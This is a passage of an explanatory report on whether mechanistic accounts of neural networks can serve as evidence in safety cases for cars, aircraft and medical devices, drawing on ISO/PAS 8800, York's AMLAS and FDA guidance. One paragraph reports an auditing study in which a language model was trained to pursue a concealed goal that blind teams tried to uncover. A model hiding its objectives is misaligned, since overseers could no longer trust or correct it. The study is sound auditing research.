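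This is a good result on a fairly easy test. If the component that crops the image makes a mistake, it seems more likely to deliver a taxiway or a straight road than an empty field. The monitor would also be most useful on images that contain the runway but lead to a large error. The network's mean error is more than twice its median, largely because of images in which the runway is covered or partly outside the frame. Valentin and colleagues do not report whether the monitor flags those images. AUROC also does not set an alarm threshold, so a manufacturer would have to choose one and report how many missed warnings and false alarms it produces.

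Another weakness is that neither the dictionary nor the monitor has been tested on independent, entirely new images. The researchers held back 30% of the images when they trained the monitor, but they had already built the dictionary from the network's activity on the test set. This overlap does not affect the network's measured accuracy. In the Daedalean example, separate groups prepared the training and test data, and the developers had no access to the test set.

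The researchers present the monitor as a way to meet the objectives on "situation representation", such as HF-01, but the fit seems loose. EASA wrote HF-01 for systems that collaborate with a pilot and can renegotiate who does what, and it intends the representation to include the pilot's state. EASA puts its own runway finder in Level 1A, the lowest category, where HF-01 does not apply. The study is more relevant to EXP-02 and EXP-03, which concern bias, unintended behaviour and the methods for finding them.

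### What an assessor could accept today

Valentin and colleagues do not claim that their evidence is ready for certification. They list several things that are still missing:

- a formal specification of which directions should count as content for a given task
- an analysis of how much the dictionary covers
- a check that the findings survive retraining with a new random seed
- causal tests, by ablating single directions or by activation scrubbing
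- results for other tasks and network designs

The specification would help most with traceability, because an assessor could compare the directions with a requirement, such as that the network must respond to threshold markings and must not depend on roads or shadows.

The seed check matters because the five runs could have reached their similar totals for reliance with different directions each time. A manufacturer is already expected to analyse stability under LM-11 and could extend that work to the dictionary.

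An assessor could reasonably accept the description of the output layer now, because it follows from the design. She could also accept the dictionary as a documented method under EXP-03, where it is at least as informative as the heat maps in the Daedalean example. The monitor could also check for crops that miss the runway, once the manufacturer had set a threshold and tested it on new images from a real camera. It would have to run alongside the usual checks on the network's inputs and outputs. She should not yet accept the claim that the network relies on the runway and ignores irrelevant cues.

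## Placing the account in a safety case

An accurate account of a network's parts contributes to safety only when someone connects it to a hazard. Even if ablation confirmed that the Stanford network relies on runway edges, an assessor would still need to know which claim about landing the aircraft that finding supports. The manufacturer has to state that connection in the safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

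*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the reason the evidence makes the claim credible.

Suppose the claim is that a detector finds stop signs in fog, and the evidence is a good score on 2,000 foggy images. The argument has to include the step that the fog in these images resembles fog on the roads where the car will drive. If engineers added the fog by computer, that step becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

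Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The standard notation also has boxes for context and assumptions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only when its stated context holds. If engineers studied only one version of a network, and only on daylight images, both limits belong in the context box.

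Lee and colleagues count mechanistic evidence as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and operational data. They also write that large neural networks cannot be interpreted mechanistically, so arguments that depend on understanding components "cannot be fully applied". These positions are consistent if mechanistic evidence supports only some parts of the safety case. Their main concern is generative and other frontier AI, and a sign detector is easier to study.

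### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

The specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends two older standards to AI in vehicles. These are ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, where a component works as built but isn't good enough for the situation it is in.

ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or the process. Each manufacturer therefore builds an assurance argument for its own project. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the argument. According to the trade site All About Industries, the evidence includes requirements, architecture, datasets, test results, runtime safeguards and monitoring in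 operation, and no single metric or final test report is enough. An account of discovered modules would fit best under architecture, although engineers normally use that word for what they designed.

No clause or annex has explainability in its title. Explainability would most likely enter a safety case through the "safety-related properties" of AI systems, which ISO says manufacturers can use to build a convincing claim. These are a subset of the general AI properties in another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines explainability, roughly, as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A heat map might meet that definition.

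Annex F is more relevant to discovered modules because it deals with identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, the step where the chain from requirement to code broke down earlier. But the annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

A module-level account fits best under the rules on verification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates these rules as requiring the manufacturer to have evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, and also "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on the pole under a stop sign is an unintended property, and a test of the listed requirements can easily miss it because those requirements don't list unintended properties.

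More guidance on using the specification may follow. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records that ISO began a project on this subject in June 2026.

### The British stop sign example

Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote his worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). It follows a camera-based sign detector from vehicle safety analysis to verification. The engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then work out what the detector must achieve in each video frame, given that the decision software sees many frames of the same sign. This produces three safety requirements:

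- **SR1:** the detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in less than 1% of frames. (This is the wording of Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example. The BSI version is ambiguous.)
- **SR3:** the detector places a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

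At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second (invented figures), a car covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and records about 173 frames, and the detector could miss the sign in eight of them. The limit in SR2 would allow one false stop-sign detection every 3.3 seconds on average, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false detections in a row would occur about once in nine hours.

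Errors in successive frames aren't independent. A billboard that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Likewise, a detector could average 95% by finding the same 95 of 100 signs in every frame and always missing the other five.

The engineers next translate all three requirements into one score, the mean average precision (mAP). It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

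The example therefore offers much the same test evidence for all three requirements. People outside the development team assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low light. Some further evidence bears mainly on one requirement:

- For SR1, a robustness analysis finds that the score stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5.
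- For SR2, the engineers train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections.
- For SR3, they train the people who draw the boxes on the images, and check a random sample of their work.

The safety case also includes evidence about the data. The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 types of sign, and remove signs that British roads don't have. They want samples of every viable combination of conditions. The original images average only about 1,200 per type of sign, fewer than the 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) that the ranges allow. Some combinations won't be viable, but this shortfall helps explain why the developers add synthetic images.

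The single score is the weakest part of this argument. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct reports against the share of signs found. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest, and makes no false reports scores 0.90. It passes even though SR1 requires 95%. Hawkins says the engineers must justify the claim that their threshold satisfies all three requirements, and an assessor should require them to do so.

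Inferring location error in metres from overlap is also difficult. Hawkins proposes showing that an overlap too poor for the mAP limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that a location error above 1.2 metres must always produce a failing score. For example, a sign 0.75 metres wide might appear 9.4 pixels wide to a camera 80 metres away. A box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short would still overlap the true box by about 80%, which many tests would count as correct. But software that estimates distance from the width of the box would place the sign almost 10 metres too far away.

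Nothing in the example concerns the network's internals.

### Adding an account of the detector's parts

Suppose the engineers now study the detector and find features for octagons, for red and for poles. On daylight test images, the detector finds the sign in 96% of frames. When they ablate the octagon feature, this falls to 11%. When they ablate the pole feature together with every backup they suspect, it falls only to 95.8%. (All these figures are invented.)

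The account can't establish the 95% for SR1. The 96% came from the test, and the account contains no information about how often the car will meet fog, bent signs or low sun. It does support the narrower claim that the detector uses the sign itself on images like those in the test. That claim belongs under the assumption that the test images represent real roads. If the detector had relied on poles, its 96% would have applied only to signs on poles.

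The account could also improve the choice of test cases. Hawkins' list of conditions includes rain and glare but not how the sign is mounted. If ablating the pole feature had cut detection to 70%, the engineers would have had good reason to add signs held by road workers or fixed to gates. The result for the octagon feature suggests testing signs with snow along their edges. If detection depends so heavily on the outline, the detector may miss such a sign in every frame of an approach, and the decision software couldn't rely on later frames to correct earlier misses.

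SR2 concerns false detections, for which the account is mainly relevant to the hazard analysis. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can trace a refined safety requirement to the root cause of an insufficiency and to its triggering condition, the situation that sets it off. Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards as objects the detector might mistake for a stop sign. An account might reveal the cause, for example that red and an octagon together are enough to produce a report, and so identify the trigger as any red octagon on a poster or shop front. This supports the claim that the engineers considered the right failures. It doesn't show that they considered all of them, since the analysis would omit a billboard unit that nobody found. It also doesn't show that false reports stay below 1%, because that rate depends on what is beside the road.

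The account helps least with SR3. Other software may convert the network's box into a position in metres, so even a perfect account of how the network draws boxes would not expose an error in the conversion. The engineers wrote that software and can check it directly.

The engineers might still use the account to design a runtime monitor. If one feature follows the outline of the sign and weakens when something covers the sign, the monitor could mark the location as uncertain whenever that feature weakens. The account would support the claim that the monitor watches the right signal. To show that the monitor works, the engineers would also have to set a threshold and count missed warnings and false alarms, as with the runway monitor.

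### York's assurance method

Paterson and colleagues describe the general method behind the example, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with an argument pattern, which is a reusable piece of a safety case with blanks for the details. The stroke-flagging program from the beginning can illustrate them, although Viz.ai did not present its evidence this way:

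1. **Scope:** state what the program does in the hospital and what could go wrong. It alerts a specialist early, and radiologists still read every scan.
2. **Requirements:** turn the safety need into measurable targets. For medical scans, Paterson and colleagues want an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms.
3. **Data:** show that the scans are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete enough, for instance across makes of scanner.
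4. **Learning:** record why the developers chose this model and this threshold.
5. **Verification:** have independent people test the model on new scans, and add formal proofs where possible.
6. **Deployment:** show that the program still meets its safety requirements inside the hospital's systems, including that the alert reaches the specialist.

A module-level account would fit best in the fifth stage. The pattern there already has a branch for formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of a mathematical model of the network. They must also argue that the model represents the real network well enough. A module-level account needs the same argument, and faithfulness tests would provide the evidence.

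AMLAS mentions interpretability only in passing. Paterson and colleagues list it among the practical qualities developers want in a component, and add that choices made for such reasons must not compromise the safety requirements. A manufacturer that trained a sparser network to make it easier to explain would therefore have to show that the network still found enough blockages.

Ward and Habli, also of York, published a separate argument pattern for interpretability in 2020. Its main claim is that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose. The manufacturer supports this claim by arguing that it uses the right interpretability method and format in the right context, meaning the right time, setting and audience.

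To illustrate these conditions, Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a general practitioner who asks why a system advised against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. A list of neurons would be useless to her. She could use an explanation that the advice came mainly from a learned link between age and risk, and that the patient's strong vital signs counted for less. She receives this explanation before the decision, in medical terms, and can disagree with it.

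The same explanation might distract a specialist who has just received a stroke alert and needs to open the scan and look for the blockage. An engineer investigating a missed blockage a month later has more time and wants the neuron-level detail.

Barez proposes judging explanations by how many errors experts catch with them, how quickly they catch them, and how often the explanations lead them to reject correct answers. A manufacturer using the York pattern could cite such a trial as evidence that the doctor will understand the explanation, which would otherwise be only an assumption.

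The experts also have to look for the right error. In another of Barez's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. In the imagined explanation, the model gave the flight too little weight and neglected jet lag, and the system offers to steer it to account for both. But jet lag doesn't explain shortness of breath, and a doctor should consider a blood clot in the lungs, which long flights make more likely. The explanation could be faithful about the weight given to the flight and still lead to a dangerous correction.

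### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

The 2026 proposal *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* divides the work between experts in the field and technical auditors, which might prevent that kind of mistake. Its premise is that behavioural testing alone cannot provide the guarantees regulators want. Under its eight requirements, the experts define the safety property, and the auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The explanation must then be in the experts' terms and include an estimate of how much it covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check its side effects.

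For the sign detector, road safety engineers might define the property as "detection does not depend on the pole". Auditors would look for the features involved and test them. They might report that the detector used shape and colour in 97 of 100 tested frames. If the detector had relied on poles and the developers had corrected this, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and that the detector hadn't become worse at finding yield signs. Barez and colleagues warn that intervening on a mechanism may work in one setting and fail in another, so the auditors would need to test the detector on more than the original images.

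Current methods still can't locate circuits automatically at scale, but a manufacturer can partly avoid that problem by asking a narrow question about one behaviour. The methods also fail to meet the requirement for a faithful translation with measured coverage. That requirement is harder to avoid in a safety case, because a reviewer needs to know how much of the behaviour the evidence covers to judge how far it supports a claim.

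### What would defeat the evidence in review

A reviewer can accept every finding in an account and still give it no weight because none of the findings is tied to a hazard. For example, a stop-sign detector may have a feature for brick walls. That finding belongs in the safety case only if the manufacturer can explain how the feature might cause a missed or false stop sign, or help prevent one. The manufacturer has to write that link down as a claim that someone could show to be false, and "we understand the network better" is too vague for that.

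Unknown coverage is equally damaging. SR1 allows the detector to miss five frames in 100. If an account explains the detector's behaviour in 90 of every 100 frames, the unexplained ten are twice the number allowed to fail, and all the failures could be among them. If the manufacturer doesn't know whether the account covers 90 frames or 50, the reviewer can't make this comparison.

The analyst may also have had too much freedom in choosing the explanation. She picks the behaviour, the layer, the dictionary, the images and the replacement value, and can keep the combination that gives the neatest result. Barez gives the example of a neuron that activates for "patient age 72", which might track age, risk factors or numbers above 50. To tell age from risk, the analyst would need to test a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. *Position* (2026) examines ten interpretability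 papers and argues that researchers must disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment singles out one cause. A manufacturer could go further and write down the claim, the test images and the conditions for failure before the analysis, as FDA expects for a clinical study.

A reviewer should hesitate if only the manufacturer's own team has obtained the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two studies that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism in a network. It argues that interpretability research itself needs auditing before it can be applied in AI safety, industry and governance, and proposes a platform for continuous review, expert-checked guidelines, and a system that tracks which arguments each claim depends on.

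For a single product, the remedy is to give a second team the network, the data and the claim, but not the first team's labels, and have that team try to reach the same conclusion. York's method already requires this kind of independence for test data. If a supplier refuses to give the second team the network's weights, the reviewer has only the supplier's word for what the network's parts do.

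## Weighing an account of internals against more testing

A manufacturer that pays a second team to check an account of a network's internals could spend that money on more test images or more miles on the road instead. Whether the check or the extra testing adds more depends on how rare the failure is and how often people who study a network's internals find its faults.

### What a clean test record proves

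Suppose a product goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. A stroke program that misses none of 300 blockages probably misses fewer than 1% of them.

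In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock treat each mile of driving as a trial. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is 3/*p*, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 250 million miles.

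The 275 million miles assumes no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Less severe events are much easier to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3.9 million miles, which a large fleet can drive quickly. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers shows 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, or 841 fewer, which implies roughly 185 crashes where the human benchmark predicts 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the same arithmetic gives about 3 crashes against a predicted 58. These are the company's own figures, but no account of a network's parts could produce numbers like them. They also came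 from cars already in service, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow the first cars on the road.

Medical software is usually easier to test. ContaCT missed about one blockage in eight, and a study with 150 blockages was enough to measure that rate to within about seven percentage points.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing on a million images of signs on poles provides almost no evidence about how the detector handles signs without poles. Suppose, for illustration, that road workers hold one stop sign in 1,000 and the detector misses all of those. A random sample of 3,000 signs has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the engineers would then see only a few extra misses among 3,000 images and might well attribute them to chance. If an account of the network gave them a reason to suspect that the detector relies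 on the pole, they could photograph 30 hand-held signs and find out in a morning.

### What a clean inspection adds

Engineers can also look for the shortcut inside the network. How much a clean result should reassure an assessor follows from Bayes' rule. Say the probability of a shortcut is 20% before anyone looks, and the method finds 70% of the shortcuts that researchers have planted in other networks, with false alarms in 10% of networks that have none. Then

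P(shortcut | clean result) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

So the inspection removes more than half of the original doubt. An alarm would raise the probability to 64%, which is a good reason to run a targeted test but not proof of a fault. The benefit shrinks quickly for a weaker method:

| Shortcuts found | False alarms | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
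|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 64% |
| 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the method raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is a shortcut, so its result is no evidence either way, however detailed the accompanying diagrams are.

Somebody therefore has to measure the error rates. If a method found 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 46% to 88%, and the probability that a shortcut is present despite a clean result could be from 3% to 13%. Planted shortcuts may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers tend to plant things they can recognise.

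A second inspection helps only if it can fail in different ways from the first. Two independent methods with the rates above would bring 20% down to 2.7%. If both methods use the same images, and every sign in those images is on a pole, they may miss the same shortcut, in which case the second adds little.

### The case for accuracy alone

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, objects to making explanation a condition for using an accurate system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Careful trials showed that both drugs worked. London would likewise require evidence that a learned component is accurate and reliable for a specified use. If a drug's mechanism is unknown, US rules require the label to state that.

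His other argument is that medical theories have often been wrong. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, tested one such theory. After a heart attack, patients with irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected suppressing those beats to save lives. The researchers enrolled patients only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats. The drugs still more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

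Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, focus on explanations of individual outputs. Doctors who see a heat map tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from other institutions. But they see a use for explanation methods among developers and auditors troubleshooting a model. An engineer's account of a sign detector falls under that use, so their objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

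The drug analogy also assumes better evidence than many devices have. Drug trials compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not, and measure what happened to them. The retrospective study of ContaCT used stored scans. Anyone who thinks validation is enough should want it to be comparable to a drug trial, and a manufacturer with only a retrospective test set needs to do more work before relying on the argument.

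### What validation missed

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions. A network trained on images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

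Networks could also tell which of the first two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network could use the source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. From the published counts, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did. A program that used only the source, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would place a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia 73% of the time and tie them 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The researchers calculated 0.861, which is higher than their network's result in Indiana.

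Testing at another hospital, which Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend, exposed this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) argue in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* that such testing won't always expose shortcuts. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy images from another, and the networks learned to use the printed markers for left and right and the position of the patient. Performance dropped at new hospitals, but they found that some shortcuts can still work there because hospitals share practices. They conclude that developers should examine how a model reaches its answers before clinics use it.

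An older case shows why a good test set may not reveal a dangerous rule. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The best neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. A third model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern held in the data because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and it would have held in any test set from those hospitals. A program that used the rule to send asthmatics home might have killed some of them. The researchers did not know whether the neural network had learned the same rule, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUROC.

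Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) retell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and propose a solution. Their model adds up one curve for each patient characteristic, plus curves for some pairs of characteristics. A doctor can look at the asthma curve, see that it slopes the wrong way and have it corrected. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model was about as accurate as a random forest, a standard method whose workings are too complex for people to follow.

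Rudin (2019) makes this the general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. If it always agreed, it would be the model itself. She prefers to build models that people can read, and disputes that they must be less accurate. One of her examples predicts rearrest from three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It is roughly as accurate as a commercial program that may use more than 130 factors.

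The argument is strong for tables of patient data, but less clearly so for images. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a bird's head "looks like" another bird's head. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment, and that image compression alone can change which examples match.

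### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

These cases all look obvious in hindsight. The inspection in the probability example is worth doing only if the method also works for someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to training images, including X-rays of hands and knees, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these artefacts. They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for named concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. None was reliable when the user did not know what to look for, and the blur was especially hard to detect. Heat maps also suggested that networks relied on an artefact they had never learned. These methods belong near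 the bottom of the earlier table.

Clinicians don't seem to do much better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 of them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heat map. A deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps that revealed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been due to chance.

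Neither study used mechanistic methods. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with more encouraging results. They trained a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier mostly learned gender, and on a balanced set of people it named the right profession only about 62% of the time. The researchers then examined the sparse autoencoder features that affected the answer, judged which ones had nothing to do with the job, and ablated them. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and after some retraining to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. They made this correction without using a balanced set. However, they had created the shortcut themselves, and gender is among the first things anyone would look for in a list of features.

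Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a better, blind test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. This result supports giving auditors access, but the successful teams also searched the training data, so it is hard to know how much mechanistic interpretability contributed.

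One blind game isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and nobody seems to have published one for cars or medical devices that an assessor could put into the formula. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods miss.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

A mechanistic method could find real faults and still not be worth using if a simpler method found them too. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways of recognising harmful intent in what users typed, including in kinds of text that were absent from training. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activity fitted to labelled examples, was almost perfect, and it can be built without knowing what any neuron does.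 Classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse, especially on unfamiliar text, and an autoencoder trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave its research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried harder to find conditions that favour the method. They compared it with ordinary tools on 113 datasets, in settings with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and use. Autoencoder features occasionally did better, but adding them to the ordinary tools did not consistently improve results. The features did help to spot spurious correlations and poor data, but simple baselines also did so when the researchers later tried them. On AxBench, the steering benchmark, prompting the model beat every other method.

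The results for locating circuits are similar. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, note that attribution methods often beat sparse autoencoder features on the MIB benchmark. But these methods also intervene on a network's internals or estimate the effect of doing so, which means the result favours one mechanistic tool over another.

AI Frontiers' commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the broadest conclusion from such failures. It argues that nobody can compress a terabyte of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which is where safety problems arise. It cites work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts behind one task, then found that those parts explained less when the format of the question changed slightly.

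This is a serious objection to any claim that a manufacturer understands its network as a whole. It is weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a detector doesn't depend on the pole, because the engineer can test that without compressing the rest of the network. The commentary's preferred alternative, representation engineering, also works on internal activity, but on patterns across many neurons. If a method's error rates are known, an assessor has no reason to care which school it belongs to.

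Sengupta and colleagues take the opposite view and want audit, certification and insurance to rest on causal evidence from inside the model. But even they warn of "explanation theater", a convincing explanation that fails under scrutiny and could give an auditor false confidence.

The negative results all concern things somebody had already thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it detects. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point. For a known suspect, such as the pole, a targeted test or a probe takes less work and is more reliable. In the MedGemma study, too, standardising the questions achieved most of the improvement. A dictionary of features is worth the effort mainly for finding suspects nobody had thought of, and the engineer should then confirm each one by testing.

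### A precedent from gene therapy

In February 2026 the FDA appeared to give mechanism a larger role in approving drugs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, covers therapies made for one patient or very few, such as an edit to a single faulty gene, where clinical evidence will come from a limited number of patients. Witcher, in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, describes it as a shift from data-based to mechanism-based evidence. If that were right, makers of learned components might hope for similar treatment.

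The details don't bear it out. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the draft creates no new pathway and leaves the legal standard of "substantial evidence" as it was. The law firm lists five elements. For a sign detector, their nearest counterparts would come from repairing a known fault:

| What the therapy's developer shows | Counterpart in repairing a sign detector |
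|---|---|
| A specific abnormality causes the disease | Reliance on the pole causes the missed signs |
| The therapy targets that cause | The engineers change the part that responds to poles |
| The course of the disease without treatment is well known | The detector's error rate before the repair is well known |
| The therapy reached and changed its target | Ablating the pole feature no longer affects detection |
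| Patients improve | The repaired detector misses fewer signs on new images |

The last row is still a test of outcomes. The heart drugs of 1991 would have satisfied the fourth row and failed the fifth.

A well-understood mechanism can reduce the number of trials the FDA expects from two to one, but it does not remove the need for a trial. Randomised trials are often impossible with so few patients, so the developer may compare treated patients with the known course of the untreated disease, and the first study in humans may also be the one that supports approval. The FDA expects one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence, which can include data on mechanism. Five days before the draft appeared, the agency's leaders had announced that one such study would be the default for all drugs, though they might ask for two if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific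 mechanism".

By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, and so about a 0.06% chance of passing two. Evidence that fully replaced the second trial would therefore have to let through only about 2.5% of useless drugs. The inspection method in the earlier example lets through 30% of networks with a shortcut.

Some experts worry that even this framework will be applied too broadly. In a comment published as Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for therapies for one or a few patients. But they point out that FDA leaders have spoken of extending it to common diseases, which conflicts with the draft's cautious wording, and they warn against lowering the agency's standards in this way.

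A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), appeared in October and covers families of related therapies. According to MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, the developer defines in advance which components may vary, such as the guide RNA that directs the edit to a patient's mutation. If the existing evidence supports it, the developer could then add a variant within those limits without a new clinical trial, but would still have to check each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. This is because knowing how a therapy reaches its target does not show what else it reaches. Similarly, knowing the circuit a detector uses to find stop signs does not show what else that circuit does.

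The analogy with networks fails in several ways. The framework exists because patients are scarce, but a carmaker can easily take 10,000 more pictures of stop signs. Knowledge of the biology behind a genetic disease usually comes from many laboratories over many years, and other scientists can dispute it. The account of a network typically comes from the company that sells it, and several different accounts may fit equally well. The FDA also weighs the risks of these therapies against the severity of the disease, and a patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably accept a risk that a pedestrian never agreed to.

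The comparison works best where test cases are scarce. A stroke program's test set might include only six blockages in some rarely affected artery. Even if the program finds all six, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that artery is 39% (the 3/n rule is too crude for so few cases). But the program may have found 300 out of 300 blockages in the common arteries. If the engineers could show by intervention that it uses the same computation for the rare artery, the reviewer would have a reason to count some of that evidence toward the rare artery, much as the FDA would count evidence from one gene-editing variant toward the next. The engineers would still need more scans of the rare artery to check whether anything else in them, such as the surrounding bone, could upset the computation.

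## Keeping the account valid after an update or an accident

An account of a network's internals describes only one version of it. Manufacturers retrain their networks when hospitals buy new scanners or cars begin operating in a new city, and an accident can force a change within weeks. After either kind of change, an assessor has to check whether the account on file still describes the product.

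### The rules on retraining

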